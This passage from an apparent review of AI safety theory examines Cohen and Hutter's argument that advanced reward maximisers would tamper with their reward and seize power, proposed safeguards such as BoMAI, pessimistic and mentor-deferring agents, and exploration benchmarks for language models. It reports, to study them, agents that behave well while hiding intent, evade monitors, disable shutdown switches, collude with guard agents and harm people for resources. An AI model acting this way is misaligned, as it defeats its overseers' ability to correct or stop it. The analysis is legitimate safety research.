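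By the calculation above, twenty bits would be enough for a million steps, so this idea deserves more attention than it has had. But the agent could also learn to control the physical channel that the button is part of, and a single general rule might cover many of the designers' exceptions in only a few bits. Cohen adds that an agent biased enough to dismiss a reasonable hypothesis without evidence would probably dismiss others too, and so be less competent. A narrow bias about reward need not spread to other hypotheses, but nobody has shown how to produce one.

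### Securing the intervention

An agent that believes the proximal hypothesis should not necessarily put a card in front of the camera straight away, because people would notice and switch the agent off. Suppose the chance of this is 1 per cent at each step while the card is there. The table compares the discounted value of using the card at once with the value of continuing to work honestly for a reward of 0.6 per step.

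| Discount factor γ | Card now, with a 1% risk per step | Honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 600 |

The short-sighted agent takes the card and is soon out of action, while the far-sighted one keeps working until it can remove the risk. Removing the risk would make the card worth 1,000. The most dangerous agents would therefore behave well for the longest, so their good behaviour would be weak evidence that they had rejected the proximal hypothesis.

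Intervening in its reward brings the agent closer to its final goal, and gaining power helps it keep the benefits, as in the ordinary case for instrumental convergence. An interviewer from Hear This Idea asked whether the argument depended mostly on power-seeking, since even an agent with the right goal might seize power to stop people from interfering. Cohen agreed that an agent certain of the distal hypothesis might also seek power. In the magic box example, it would use that power to make the world better, because the box is assumed to measure how good the world is.

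The fifth assumption is that there is probably some way to gain lasting control. The best objection is that designers can restrict the agent's actions. A program that can only make chess moves has no obvious way to gain such control. Cohen accepts that physical restrictions could make the assumption false, and has himself proposed sealing the agent in a room with the person who rewards it. He doubts that many developers would go to this trouble unless the law required it.

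He thinks some other restrictions are less promising. If a person has to approve each action, the agent needs a plan made of innocent-looking actions, but any plan for gaining power would need to avoid suspicion anyway. Designers can also build an agent that plans as if nobody will ever press its off switch, so it has no reason to disable the switch. But the agent might still start a second program that protects the reward channel, and switching off the agent would not stop that program.

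Monitoring the agent's predictions is more promising. If the designers never give a reward above 0.9, a plan that the agent expects to yield 1 forever must involve an intervention. If they detect such a plan, they could destroy the machine before it acts. This works only if the agent's plans do not take the monitor into account. If the designers instead train the agent to avoid triggering the monitor, it has a reason to intervene and give itself 0.9. Cohen therefore supports using such tools to catch a dangerous agent, which would also let developers correct a design before it did damage.

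Another proposal, which challenges the sixth assumption, is to have other advanced agents stand guard. If the guards also maximise reward, the first agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse. One could instead give a guard the opposite goal, so that it gains whenever the first agent loses. Cohen compares this to two basketball players shooting from opposite sides in the hope that their balls will always collide above the hoop, although one will score as soon as the other slips.

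His reply treats every guard as a reward maximiser that plans far ahead, but a guard might refuse the offer if any of the first four assumptions fails for it, for example if it is biased towards the distal hypothesis. The guards also do not have to succeed for ever if they give people enough warning to shut everything down.

### From control to harm

The argument that an agent would kill people to secure its reward depends on competition for resources. When asked on Hear This Idea why an agent that already had its card in place would do anything more, Cohen replied that a comet might hit it. If the agent can use energy to reduce its chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, it will, because it has no other use for that energy. People need some of the same energy to grow food. In an article on the news site The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying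 a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

The argument requires that the agent always expects a little more protection to be worth what it takes to get it. But attacking people is also risky. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of losing its reward if it leaves people alone, and an attack would remove that danger but has a one-in-100,000 chance of backfiring. The agent would then leave them alone. Cohen himself makes a similar point when he says that an agent nearly certain of maximum reward would not tamper with its own computer, because doing something new might go wrong.

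Whether the agent harms people depends on how large an advantage it has when it intervenes, which the six assumptions do not determine. An agent in full control of the world's infrastructure might see no risk in taking the energy it wants, and taking it would harm people. An agent that had secured its reward without such control might prefer to be left alone.

In his essay, Cohen puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 39 per cent or more, using estimates he describes as deliberately optimistic. He gives a 48 per cent chance to governments or other groups successfully preventing dangerous AI, 3 per cent to every developer being careful, and 10 per cent to at least one assumption failing in every dangerously advanced agent that careless developers build. He adds these figures as if only one of the outcomes could happen, which gives the highest possible chance of survival,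 61 per cent.

The 10 per cent can seem low for an argument with six uncertain premises. Cohen's reason is that the assumptions have to hold for only one of these agents. If ten agents each independently had a 90 per cent chance of breaking an assumption, the chance that all ten would do so is about 35 per cent. But the agents would probably share designs and training methods, so they would not be independent. If Turner's objection is right about one of them, it may well be right about most.

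### Optimising the current reward function

Tom Everitt and colleagues have looked for designs that give an agent no incentive to tamper with its reward, however capable it becomes. One of these, from 2021, is current-reward-function optimisation. It applies when the reward comes from a program the agent can consult, such as the one that reads the digits in the camera image. Let Rₖ be the program in place at a future step k, R₀ the program in place now, and oₖ the image at step k. An ordinary agent and a current-reward-function agent then add up different predictions:

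ordinary agent: Σ Rₖ(oₖ)

current-reward-function agent: Σ R₀(oₖ)

Suppose either agent could rewrite the program so that it always returned 1. The ordinary agent would value this at 1 per step. The other agent, like Hibbard's, judges the change by its current standard, so it would gain nothing if the images still showed 0.6.

However, the agent may have a reason to resist other people's changes to the program. If the designers later corrected a mistake in it, the agent's actions from then on would probably score worse by the current version.

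The design also doesn't remove the incentive to cover the display with the card. The present program would read the "1" in the image and return 1, so the current-reward-function agent would want to cover the display as much as the ordinary agent would. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function input tampering and treat it as a separate problem. The remedy, as in Hibbard's proposal, is to evaluate the state of the world instead of the image. A program that took the number on the box itself as its input would return 0.6 regardless of the camera image.

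This would require the agent to know which part of the world is the box and how its actions affect that part. Designers can supply this knowledge in chess or in a simulated maze. Cohen objects that in the real world they would have to write an accurate model of everything relevant by hand, which nobody can do. If the agent learns the model instead, it faces the same matching problem as Hibbard's agent. The remedy works by giving the agent knowledge of the true dynamics, which the power-seeking theorems also assume it has.

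Cohen has more hope for designs that prevent the agent from testing the two hypotheses. In the simplest design, the agent stops receiving reward after training and knows this. It still tries to earn the reward it would have received, but it can no longer learn which hypothesis is true by covering the display. Everitt's 2018 thesis describes a more flexible version, in which the agent considers what rewards it would have seen if it had followed a policy known to be safe. It judges its plans using only the beliefs those rewards would support. A safe policy never covers the display, so the agent's credence in the proximal hypothesis stays at 10 per cent.

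Such an agent maximises its average reward across the two hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. If it only guards a card, it expects 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per step. If it only works, it expects 0.6. If it can set up a card and still work as well as before, it expects 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. Cohen predicts that a very capable agent would do both, spending vast resources on protecting the card and on making the world better. The designers would gain this protection against the proximal hypothesis but lose much of their ability to correct the agent's understanding of its goal once it was at work.

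## How caution about the unknown changes the predictions

Most of the agents discussed so far maximise expected reward under one prior, plan far ahead and explore for themselves. Designers could instead make an agent plan for the worst case, consider only the near future, or leave exploration to someone else. Theorems support all three changes, but the changes affect option-seeking in different ways, and one of them can make an agent try harder to avoid shutdown.

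### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define a Bayesian agent that ranks its hypotheses by posterior probability. It keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share β of its belief, and then follows the policy that achieves:

max over π of ( min over h in the kept set of V(π, h) )

In the earlier choice between a safe action and an untried one, with γ at 0.9 and β at 0.95, the agent keeps the bad case in its set unless it is more than 95 per cent sure of the good case. While the bad case is in the set, the agent values a trial as if that case were true. The trial is then worth 4.5 if the bad case is reversible and 0 if it is a trap, both less than the safe action's 5.

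| Agent | Tries the action if the bad case is reversible | Tries it if the bad case is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | p above 9% | p above 50% |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.95 | p above 95% | p above 95% |

Such an agent would learn very little alone, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its beliefs. It lets the mentor choose the action if, under those hypotheses, the mentor would beat the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers when every action has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero.

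Their main safety result concerns unprecedented events. Let E be something that has never happened, such as the agent taking control of a power station. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ′ be an environment that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 for ever. As with a dogmatic prior, no evidence can change their relative weights until E happens. If μ′ is in the kept set, causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least:

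1 − (1 − β) / ( c × w(μ) )

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment, and c is the weight of μ′ divided by the weight of μ. The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it. A dogmatic prior has to make AIXI almost certain of disaster, but a pessimistic agent only needs to give disaster a probability slightly above 1 − β.

The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. Suppose the agent has watched its mentor long enough to give the true environment a weight of one half, and a program needs ten extra bits to detect E, so c is about 1/1,000. With β at 0.95, the formula gives no guarantee. A 99 per cent guarantee requires a β of 0.999995. Events that take longer to describe need an even higher β, and "a catastrophe for humanity" may take very long to describe. The agent also cannot avoid everything unprecedented, because every action is new if described in enough detail.

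### Fewer options, or more control

Pessimism can reverse the majorities in the power-seeking theorems. In the two-button room, a pessimistic agent that can press only once and does not know which button is which judges the room by the worse of its two outcomes. It therefore chooses the room over the dead end only if the dead end is the worst of the three outcomes. This is true in two of the six possible orderings of three different utilities, so the agent chooses the dead end in the other four. An agent that knows which button is which chooses the room in four of the six.

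The agent still values learning when it knows that doing so is harmless. If it can look behind the panel before pressing, it gets the better outcome instead of expecting the worse one, an average gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 per step. A Bayes-optimal agent gains only half as much. So a pessimistic agent avoids options it does not understand, but may give up more than other agents would to understand them safely.

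Cohen and Hutter point out that, if the agent's set is large enough, it would judge unprecedented attempts to gain control not to be instrumentally useful. They also argue informally that the agent would not tamper with its reward, because it would judge tampering by the hypothesis that reward tracks the operators' satisfaction, but they do not claim to have settled that question.

These arguments assume that the agent has a harmless alternative. Suppose instead that the agent suspects people are about to switch it off. It could disable the switch, but would then have to spend some time guarding the switch. The table gives the agent's reward per step under three hypotheses.

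| Hypothesis | Probability | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will use the switch, and disabling it is harmless | 87% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| People are about to use it, and disabling it prevents this | 10% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Nobody will use it, but disabling it ends in disaster | 3% | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected reward leaves the switch alone, which is worth 0.45, compared with 0.39 for disabling it. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.95 keeps only the first two hypotheses. Its worst case is 0 for leaving the switch alone and 0.4 for disabling it, so it prefers to disable it. With β at 0.98, the agent keeps all three hypotheses, both choices have a worst case of 0, and it defers to its mentor. Moderate pessimism is therefore the dangerous kind here, because the agent considers the risk of shutdown but ignores the less likely danger of resisting.

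A first shutdown is also unprecedented, so a very pessimistic agent has some reason to avoid it. Designers could weaken that reason by routinely switching the agent off and on again while the mentor is in charge, which would give the agent evidence that reward resumes after a shutdown.

Caution lowers the agent's performance, but the agent can still outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 1/2. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains where people overlook patterns that are very probably real. But they do not bound how long the agent takes to match its mentor, and nobody can run the agent with a large set of hypotheses. They also mention a 2003 study in which extreme pessimism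 did more harm than good.

### Caring only about the current episode

A different approach is to keep the agent from caring about a future in which power would be useful. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which works in episodes of limited length and maximises only its reward in the current one. The set-up prevents its actions from affecting the outside world until the episode ends. By then all of that episode's rewards are fixed, so power over the outside world cannot increase them.

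Both parts of the design are necessary. Suppose that honest work gives 0.6 per step, and that taking control of the reward takes k steps without reward and then gives 1 per step. In an episode of m steps, taking control is worthwhile if:

m − k > 0.6 × m

An agent with a hundred steps would gain power if doing so took fewer than 40, so a short horizon rules out only slow ways of gaining power. BoMAI has no incentive to gain power in the outside world because no plan that works through the outside world, however fast, can increase its reward within the episode. It still has reason to keep useful options open within the episode.

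Cohen and colleagues present BoMAI as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis. But the exception depends on what the agent believes, because BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise. It might consider both the distal hypothesis, that its reward is the number the operator enters, and the proximal hypothesis, that its reward is the number the computer's memory eventually holds. Under the proximal hypothesis, BoMAI would have a reason to trick the operator into starting something that later changes the memory.

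The remedy is a prior that penalises each hypothesis, a program that models the environment, for the memory it needs to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a hypothesis's weight by a fixed factor below 1. If the true environment keeps the outside world separate during an episode, a program can calculate outside events after the episode ends. A program in which the agent's actions affect its current reward through the outside world must also track those events during the episode, which takes more memory.

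This reasoning becomes a theorem if one assumes that every sufficiently accurate dangerous hypothesis needs more memory than the true one. Under that assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually stops using dangerous hypotheses and never resumes approaches 1 as the designers make the penalty more severe. The assumption is plausible but has little direct evidence. Cohen and colleagues found that memory use by the better-performing entries on a public leaderboard for learning algorithms increased with the size of the environment. This supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it does not test whether dangerous hypotheses need more memory than the true one. The theorem also covers only BoMAI's eventual behavior, so BoMAI might have goals in the outside world while it is still learning.

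BoMAI plans with only its most probable hypothesis, so it never experiments to learn. Instead, a human mentor takes over for some whole episodes, with a probability proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from the episode. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability falls to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor.

A short horizon limits the agent's usefulness. BoMAI has no reason to work toward results that arrive after the episode ends, and the operator has to reward its answers before anyone can test them in the world. BoMAI therefore has an incentive to be convincing, and to be right only to the extent that the operator can detect errors. Cohen and colleagues think people could correct this problem by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal.

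### Letting a mentor explore

BoMAI and the pessimistic agent both rely on a mentor to show them what they will not try. Mentee, the agent that avoided the traps in the earlier grid experiment, also delegates its exploration, but otherwise maximises expected reward over a long future. Cohen and colleagues designed it as an alternative to asymptotically optimal agents, which have to try everything.

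Mentee considers letting its mentor act for periods of every length m. If G(m, k) is the information it expected, k steps ago, to gain from the next m steps of mentoring, the probability that it defers at the current step is:

Σ over m Σ over k from 0 to m − 1 of [ 1 / (m²(m + 1)) × min( 1, (η / m) × G(m, k) ) ]

The constant η sets how readily Mentee defers. The weights add up to 1, so the probability of deferring never exceeds 1. With η at 0.1, expecting to learn 1 bit from a single step of mentoring adds 5 percentage points to that probability. Including recent estimates as well as the current one keeps the probability high long enough for the mentor to have a chance to complete a plan of several steps.

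The information can be about the environment or about the mentor's policy. As with Inq, there is only a finite amount to learn, so Mentee's probability of deferring falls to zero. By then, it predicts accurately what would happen if it followed the mentor. When it does not defer, it follows the policy it believes is best, so it eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

In the grid experiment, the mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than the mentor or any of the three asymptotically optimal agents, although it deferred to the mentor on only about 6.7 per cent of steps (plus or minus 2.5 points). A mentor that moves at random is easy to outperform, so the experiment mainly shows that a mentor can be useful by knowing what to avoid. Mentee lost some reward because the mentor kept leading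 it away from the reward dispensers.

Mentee is safe only while it explores, which it does by deferring to its mentor. Cohen and colleagues warn that when it is not deferring, it may still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief. Nothing prevents it from seeking power at those times either. If it believes that taking control of something would increase its reward, it will do so without asking its mentor, even if the mentor would never do the same.

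### How much help an agent needs

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives a stronger guarantee than Mentee's, because it limits regret, which counts falling into a trap as a loss. The mentor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run.
- It takes a long-run optimal action with a probability of more than some fixed ε.

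These conditions make the mentor's choices informative. In the earlier example, the agent does not know which of actions a and b leads to a trap. If it delegates and the mentor chooses a, then a must be safe, because the mentor would never choose an action that leads to a trap. The agent thus learns from a single delegation what it could not work out by reasoning alone.

In general, Kosoy's agent uses Thompson sampling and keeps each sampled hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If not, it delegates to the mentor. It discards hypotheses that become too improbable.

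Kosoy proves that the agent's average loss per step shrinks at least as fast as (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999999 makes the agent look ten thousand times further ahead, but it needs only about ten times as many delegations, and the bound on its average loss is ten times lower. The mentor only has to take the best action occasionally. The proof covers only finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses has to be true.

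This guarantee makes the predictions of the power-seeking theorems more relevant. A patient agent that loses almost nothing compared with the optimal policy must usually avoid shutdown whenever shutdown would greatly reduce its long-run reward. Kosoy's conditions require the mentor to avoid such shutdowns too. A mentor who allowed a shutdown that reduced the agent's long-run reward would break the first condition, and the guarantee would no longer apply. If the mentor does accept such a shutdown, the agent's check may still restrain the agent, but nobody has proved that the agent would then perform well.

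Plaut and colleagues instead measure the agent against its mentor, so the mentor does not need to be optimal. In their 2024 paper, they treat the payoff at each step as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, because small risks add up.

To avoid the choice between constant questions and near-certain catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if there were no catastrophes, and that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent is in situation s and uses the action that the mentor recommended in s′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most:

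L × distance(s, s′)

The constant L sets how quickly advice becomes unreliable. The agent predicts what the mentor would do and looks for a similar situation in which the mentor did that. If it finds none close enough, it asks the mentor. As the agent's lifetime grows, the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero, and so does its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor.

Plaut and colleagues extended this in 2025 to agents that must also earn reward in environments with irreversible dynamics and infinitely many states. They prove that an agent good enough at avoiding catastrophe in general also ends up in states nearly as good as the mentor's. Over T steps, both its loss of reward and its number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows the resulting share of steps on which the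 agent asks a question, ignoring constant factors.

| Dimensions n | Share after a million steps | Steps needed for a share of about 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | A million |
| 10 | 53% | 10^33 |

In any realistically complicated environment, such an agent would therefore depend on its mentor almost indefinitely. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. Plaut and colleagues suggest that collecting examples beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

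In return, designers get an agent whose prospects stay close to its mentor's. It has no separate tendency to accumulate options, because it learns only from the mentor's choices and does not use the rewards it receives. If the mentor seeks power, the agent will learn to seek it too.

### Caution without a mentor

A mentor may not always be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while following the policy gives at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad. The agent knows that the policy works in familiar situations, and the reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

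Suppose the policy gives 0.5 in a familiar situation and its reward changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. An agent that tries it 20 units away loses at most 1.5, which later gains could make up for, but at 2,000 units it could lose 199.5. Liaw and Plaut's agent therefore experiments only within a trusted region and abstains elsewhere. The region is larger for agents with longer lifetimes. If situations arise independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's average loss per step shrinks to zero.

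They also prove that some caution is necessary and that caution is not always enough. An agent that always follows the policy on the first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is extremely unfamiliar, no agent can be sure of doing well, because it cannot safely find out whether the policy works.

The agent's safety depends on having a risk-free way to do nothing. A self-driving car on a motorway has no such option. Neither does an agent whose operators will switch it off if it stops working, and for that agent, doing nothing may be irreversible.

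## What trained agents show so far

The agents in the earlier sections follow formulas such as Bayes' rule. Real AI systems are neural networks that developers train to predict data well or earn reward, without programming those formulas into them. The theory applies to these systems only to the extent that training makes them behave like the agents it describes.

### How training can produce a Bayes-optimal agent

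Suppose developers train one network on many tasks, drawing each task at random and never telling the network which one it has. This is called meta-learning. If w(h) is the share of tasks with dynamics h, training pushes the network's policy π towards the highest value of:

Σ over h of w(h) × V(π, h)

A Bayes-optimal policy maximises the same sum, with w as its prior. If training fully succeeds and the network has enough memory, the trained agent is therefore Bayes-optimal, with the mix of training tasks as its prior.

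*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on 14 small tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten, the network predicted the next observation, such as the next toss of a coin with unknown bias. In the other four, it chose between two slot machines for 20 steps. The networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. Their memories also held the information a Bayesian agent would keep, though not always in its most compact form. For example, a network might store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, although only the counts matter. Networks that were given only a few recent steps did much worse.

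None of these tasks contained a trap, and a prior learned from harmless tasks can be dangerous elsewhere. For example, in the earlier choice between a safe action and an untried one, the untried action might be good in 20 per cent of training tasks and reversibly bad in the rest. A fully trained network would try it, because a trial is worth 5.6 and the safe action 5. If developers then put the network in an environment where the bad case is a trap, it would still try the action, although a trial is now worth only 2. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the general problem that such agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain they were. It proposes changes to meta-training that make agents respond to their own lack of knowledge.

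### Bayes-adaptive training of language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to language models in *Beyond Markovian*. They train a model to solve mathematics problems by treating each of several candidate answers as a hypothesis about which one earns the reward. The model learns to change strategy when the results contradict its current hypothesis. It needed up to 50 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) than a model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

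Zhang and colleagues also prove that learning from failed attempts can greatly improve an agent's success rate. If four answers are equally likely, a policy that ignores what it has already tried succeeds at most a quarter of the time, while one that rules out failed answers always succeeds eventually. But the proof assumes that the agent can back out of a wrong answer. The agent is also uncertain only about which answer is right, because its actions only add text.

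Other training methods reward exploration across several attempts. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give a model up to three attempts at each task and let it write notes after a failure. Success on the second attempt counts for 0.6 and on the third for 0.36. Suppose the model could spend its whole first attempt investigating and then be sure to succeed on the second, for a value of 0.6. If each direct attempt succeeds with probability s, making up to three of them is worth:

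s + 0.6 × (1 − s) × s + 0.36 × (1 − s)² × s

This is below 0.6 when s is less than about 40 per cent, so investigating is worthwhile only on hard tasks. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

Each new attempt starts from the same initial state, so when a mine ends the first attempt at Minesweeper, the only effect on the second is that the model knows where not to click. This training relies on periodic resets, which Plaut and colleagues criticised learning theory for assuming, and it gives a model no incentive to distinguish a setback from a permanent loss.

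In *ECHO*, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) reward information more directly. Their model must find a secret number by asking questions, and most of its reward for each question is the share of remaining candidates that the answer eliminates. With 100 candidates left, asking whether the number is even earns 0.5, and asking again earns nothing. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to solve the game about as often as frontier models do. This reward works well here because everything the model can learn about the number helps it to win. Nath and colleagues distinguish this setting from a Bayes-adaptive MDP because the model is uncertain about a hidden fact but usually knows how its actions work.

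Developers can also train a model to imitate an ideal Bayesian reasoner. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that this produced nearly Bayesian behaviour, while training on the true answers did not. A plausible reason is that a true answer does not show how confident the model should have been given the evidence. The imitating model also represented quantities from Bayes' rule in its middle layers and partly used them to make recommendations.

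*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a language agent that uses Thompson sampling instead of exact Bayes-adaptive planning and explores efficiently, even in word games such as Wordle. An agent built this way could also have Thompson sampling's weakness in environments with traps.

### Do language models explore when it pays?

Without special training, language models have often explored too little. A 2024 study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that models did not explore reliably without substantial help. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two peers. In most of the 30 runs, they settled on one peer within a few rounds, often the worse one, and stayed with it. A Bayes-optimal agent can also settle on the worse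 option after bad luck, but these agents had more than 40 rounds left and would have lost little by checking the other peer again. A simple algorithm that favours less-tried options usually found the better peer.

The words in a task can affect exploration as much as the rewards do. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three fairly small models a choice of three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The options had either meaningless labels or the labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which were sometimes the wrong way round. The table shows the models' regret when the task was to recommend clothing, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

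| Agent | Meaningless labels | Accurate labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB1, a standard algorithm that ignores labels | 0.15 | – | – |

When the labels were reversed, OLMo kept choosing the worst option and never learned that the others were better. This resembles AIXI with a dogmatic prior, except that OLMo could have tried the other options at little risk.

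Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, which left the differences between the options unchanged but made the models explore much more. This may be rational, because a model trained mostly on text about positive rewards might treat a negative one as evidence that something better is available.

Larger models can learn a great deal by experiment. *ExplorationBench* (2026) gives ten frontier systems a manual that is wrong about an unfamiliar programming language. For example, a command to print 100 prints 127. Each system runs test programs for four rounds and then solves 70 new problems without being able to run any code. The table gives the percentage of problems that each of four systems solved. Each system explored three times, and the first column comes from the start of its best run.

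| System | Before exploring | Best run | Worst run | Told the rules at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 | 89.0 | 49.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.0 | 88.1 | 73.8 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.4 | 79.0 | 6.2 | 79.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 | 79.0 | 5.7 | 53.8 |

In their best runs, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did better after exploring than after being told the rules, perhaps because experimenting also gave them practice. But scores from two runs of the same system could differ by more than 70 points, so a prediction about what an agent knows after exploring may hold in one run but not another.

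*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) adds a hidden rule that changes without warning. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9. Letting the systems keep evidence from earlier test cases raised scores by 9.4 points on average, and keeping the rule fixed raised them by 6.2. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, ran about five experiments per episode. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran 113 but scored below the two leaders.

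Neither benchmark lowers the score for running experiments. By Good's theorem, an ideal agent would never turn down evidence that carries no penalty. Running very few experiments is therefore a clear mistake, but a system that runs many has not shown that it can judge when evidence is worth a penalty.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, because later answers earn slightly less in its tasks. In one task, an object is under one of four cups and the agent has already ruled out two. Guessing now succeeds half the time. Lifting one more cup reveals where the object is, so looking first is better unless waiting one step halves the reward.

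Before each action, the models also listed the answers they still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and a model had listed several answers, untrained models answered anyway on 3 to 68 per cent of turns, depending on the model and task. Sin and colleagues then trained the models with a reward based on the exact posterior, which the simulator can calculate. This reduced the rate to between 0.1 and 2.2 per cent. The trained models did not choose more informative steps than before, but they learned to keep going until they had enough evidence.

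This result matters for the theory of option value, which assumes that an agent acts on its uncertainty. An agent that writes "it could be either" and then commits at random has a reason to keep its options open but does not act on it. If such an agent fails to seek options, we can infer little about its beliefs.

### What a competent agent must know

Poor exploration would matter less if agents that perform well had to know their environment anyway. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind for agents that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps such as "reach this state, then take that action". If an agent's chance of success on every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, someone who observes only its choices can work out the environment's transition probabilities approximately.

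The proof in effect offers the agent bets. Suppose an action leads to a certain room with probability 0.35, and the agent has to use it 20 times. It can succeed in two ways:

- It presses A first and then enters the room at most k times.
- It presses B first and then enters the room more than k times.

An optimal agent presses B when k is 6 or less and A when k is 7 or more. The change at 7 reveals a probability of about 7/20, or 0.35. If P is the true probability, the error of such an estimate is at most:

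√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table applies this formula with δ = 0.1. Its last column gives the goal length at which the formula guarantees an error of at most a tenth of the true probability.

| True probability | Largest error, goals of 101 steps | Goal length needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | About 220 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | About 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | About 220,000 |

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable agent need not have learned rare transitions. It can therefore be badly wrong about a one-in-a-thousand event. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned its environment's dynamics at all.

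The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed dynamics, in which every state can be reached from every other. This rules out traps, including permanent shutdown. The bets depend on every state being reachable because the agent has to return and repeat the same action many times, which it can't do if the action shuts it down permanently.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two other restrictions. The result also holds for agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between A and B would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. The result also extends to partly observed environments, but the goals then refer to hidden states, so an agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes still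 assumes that every state remains reachable.

An agent with a single goal needs to know much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an observer who initially finds all possible dynamics equally likely. With n states and m actions, learning the optimal policy for one reward function gives the observer exactly n × log₂ m bits about the dynamics. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities.

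For an agent that can handle many long tasks, the theorems of Turner and colleagues may therefore be a reasonable guide to behaviour within those tasks, because the agent's beliefs about their common, reversible transitions must be nearly right. Competence at these tasks doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs about shutdown, sabotage or a first attempt to escape oversight, which are rare or irreversible. A language model could learn about these events from text, and may know what an off switch does without having used one. But the reversed labels in *Semantic Bandits* show that beliefs drawn from words can also be wrong, and trying an irreversible action is not a safe way to correct a mistaken belief about it.

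### Exploiting a test and seizing the reward

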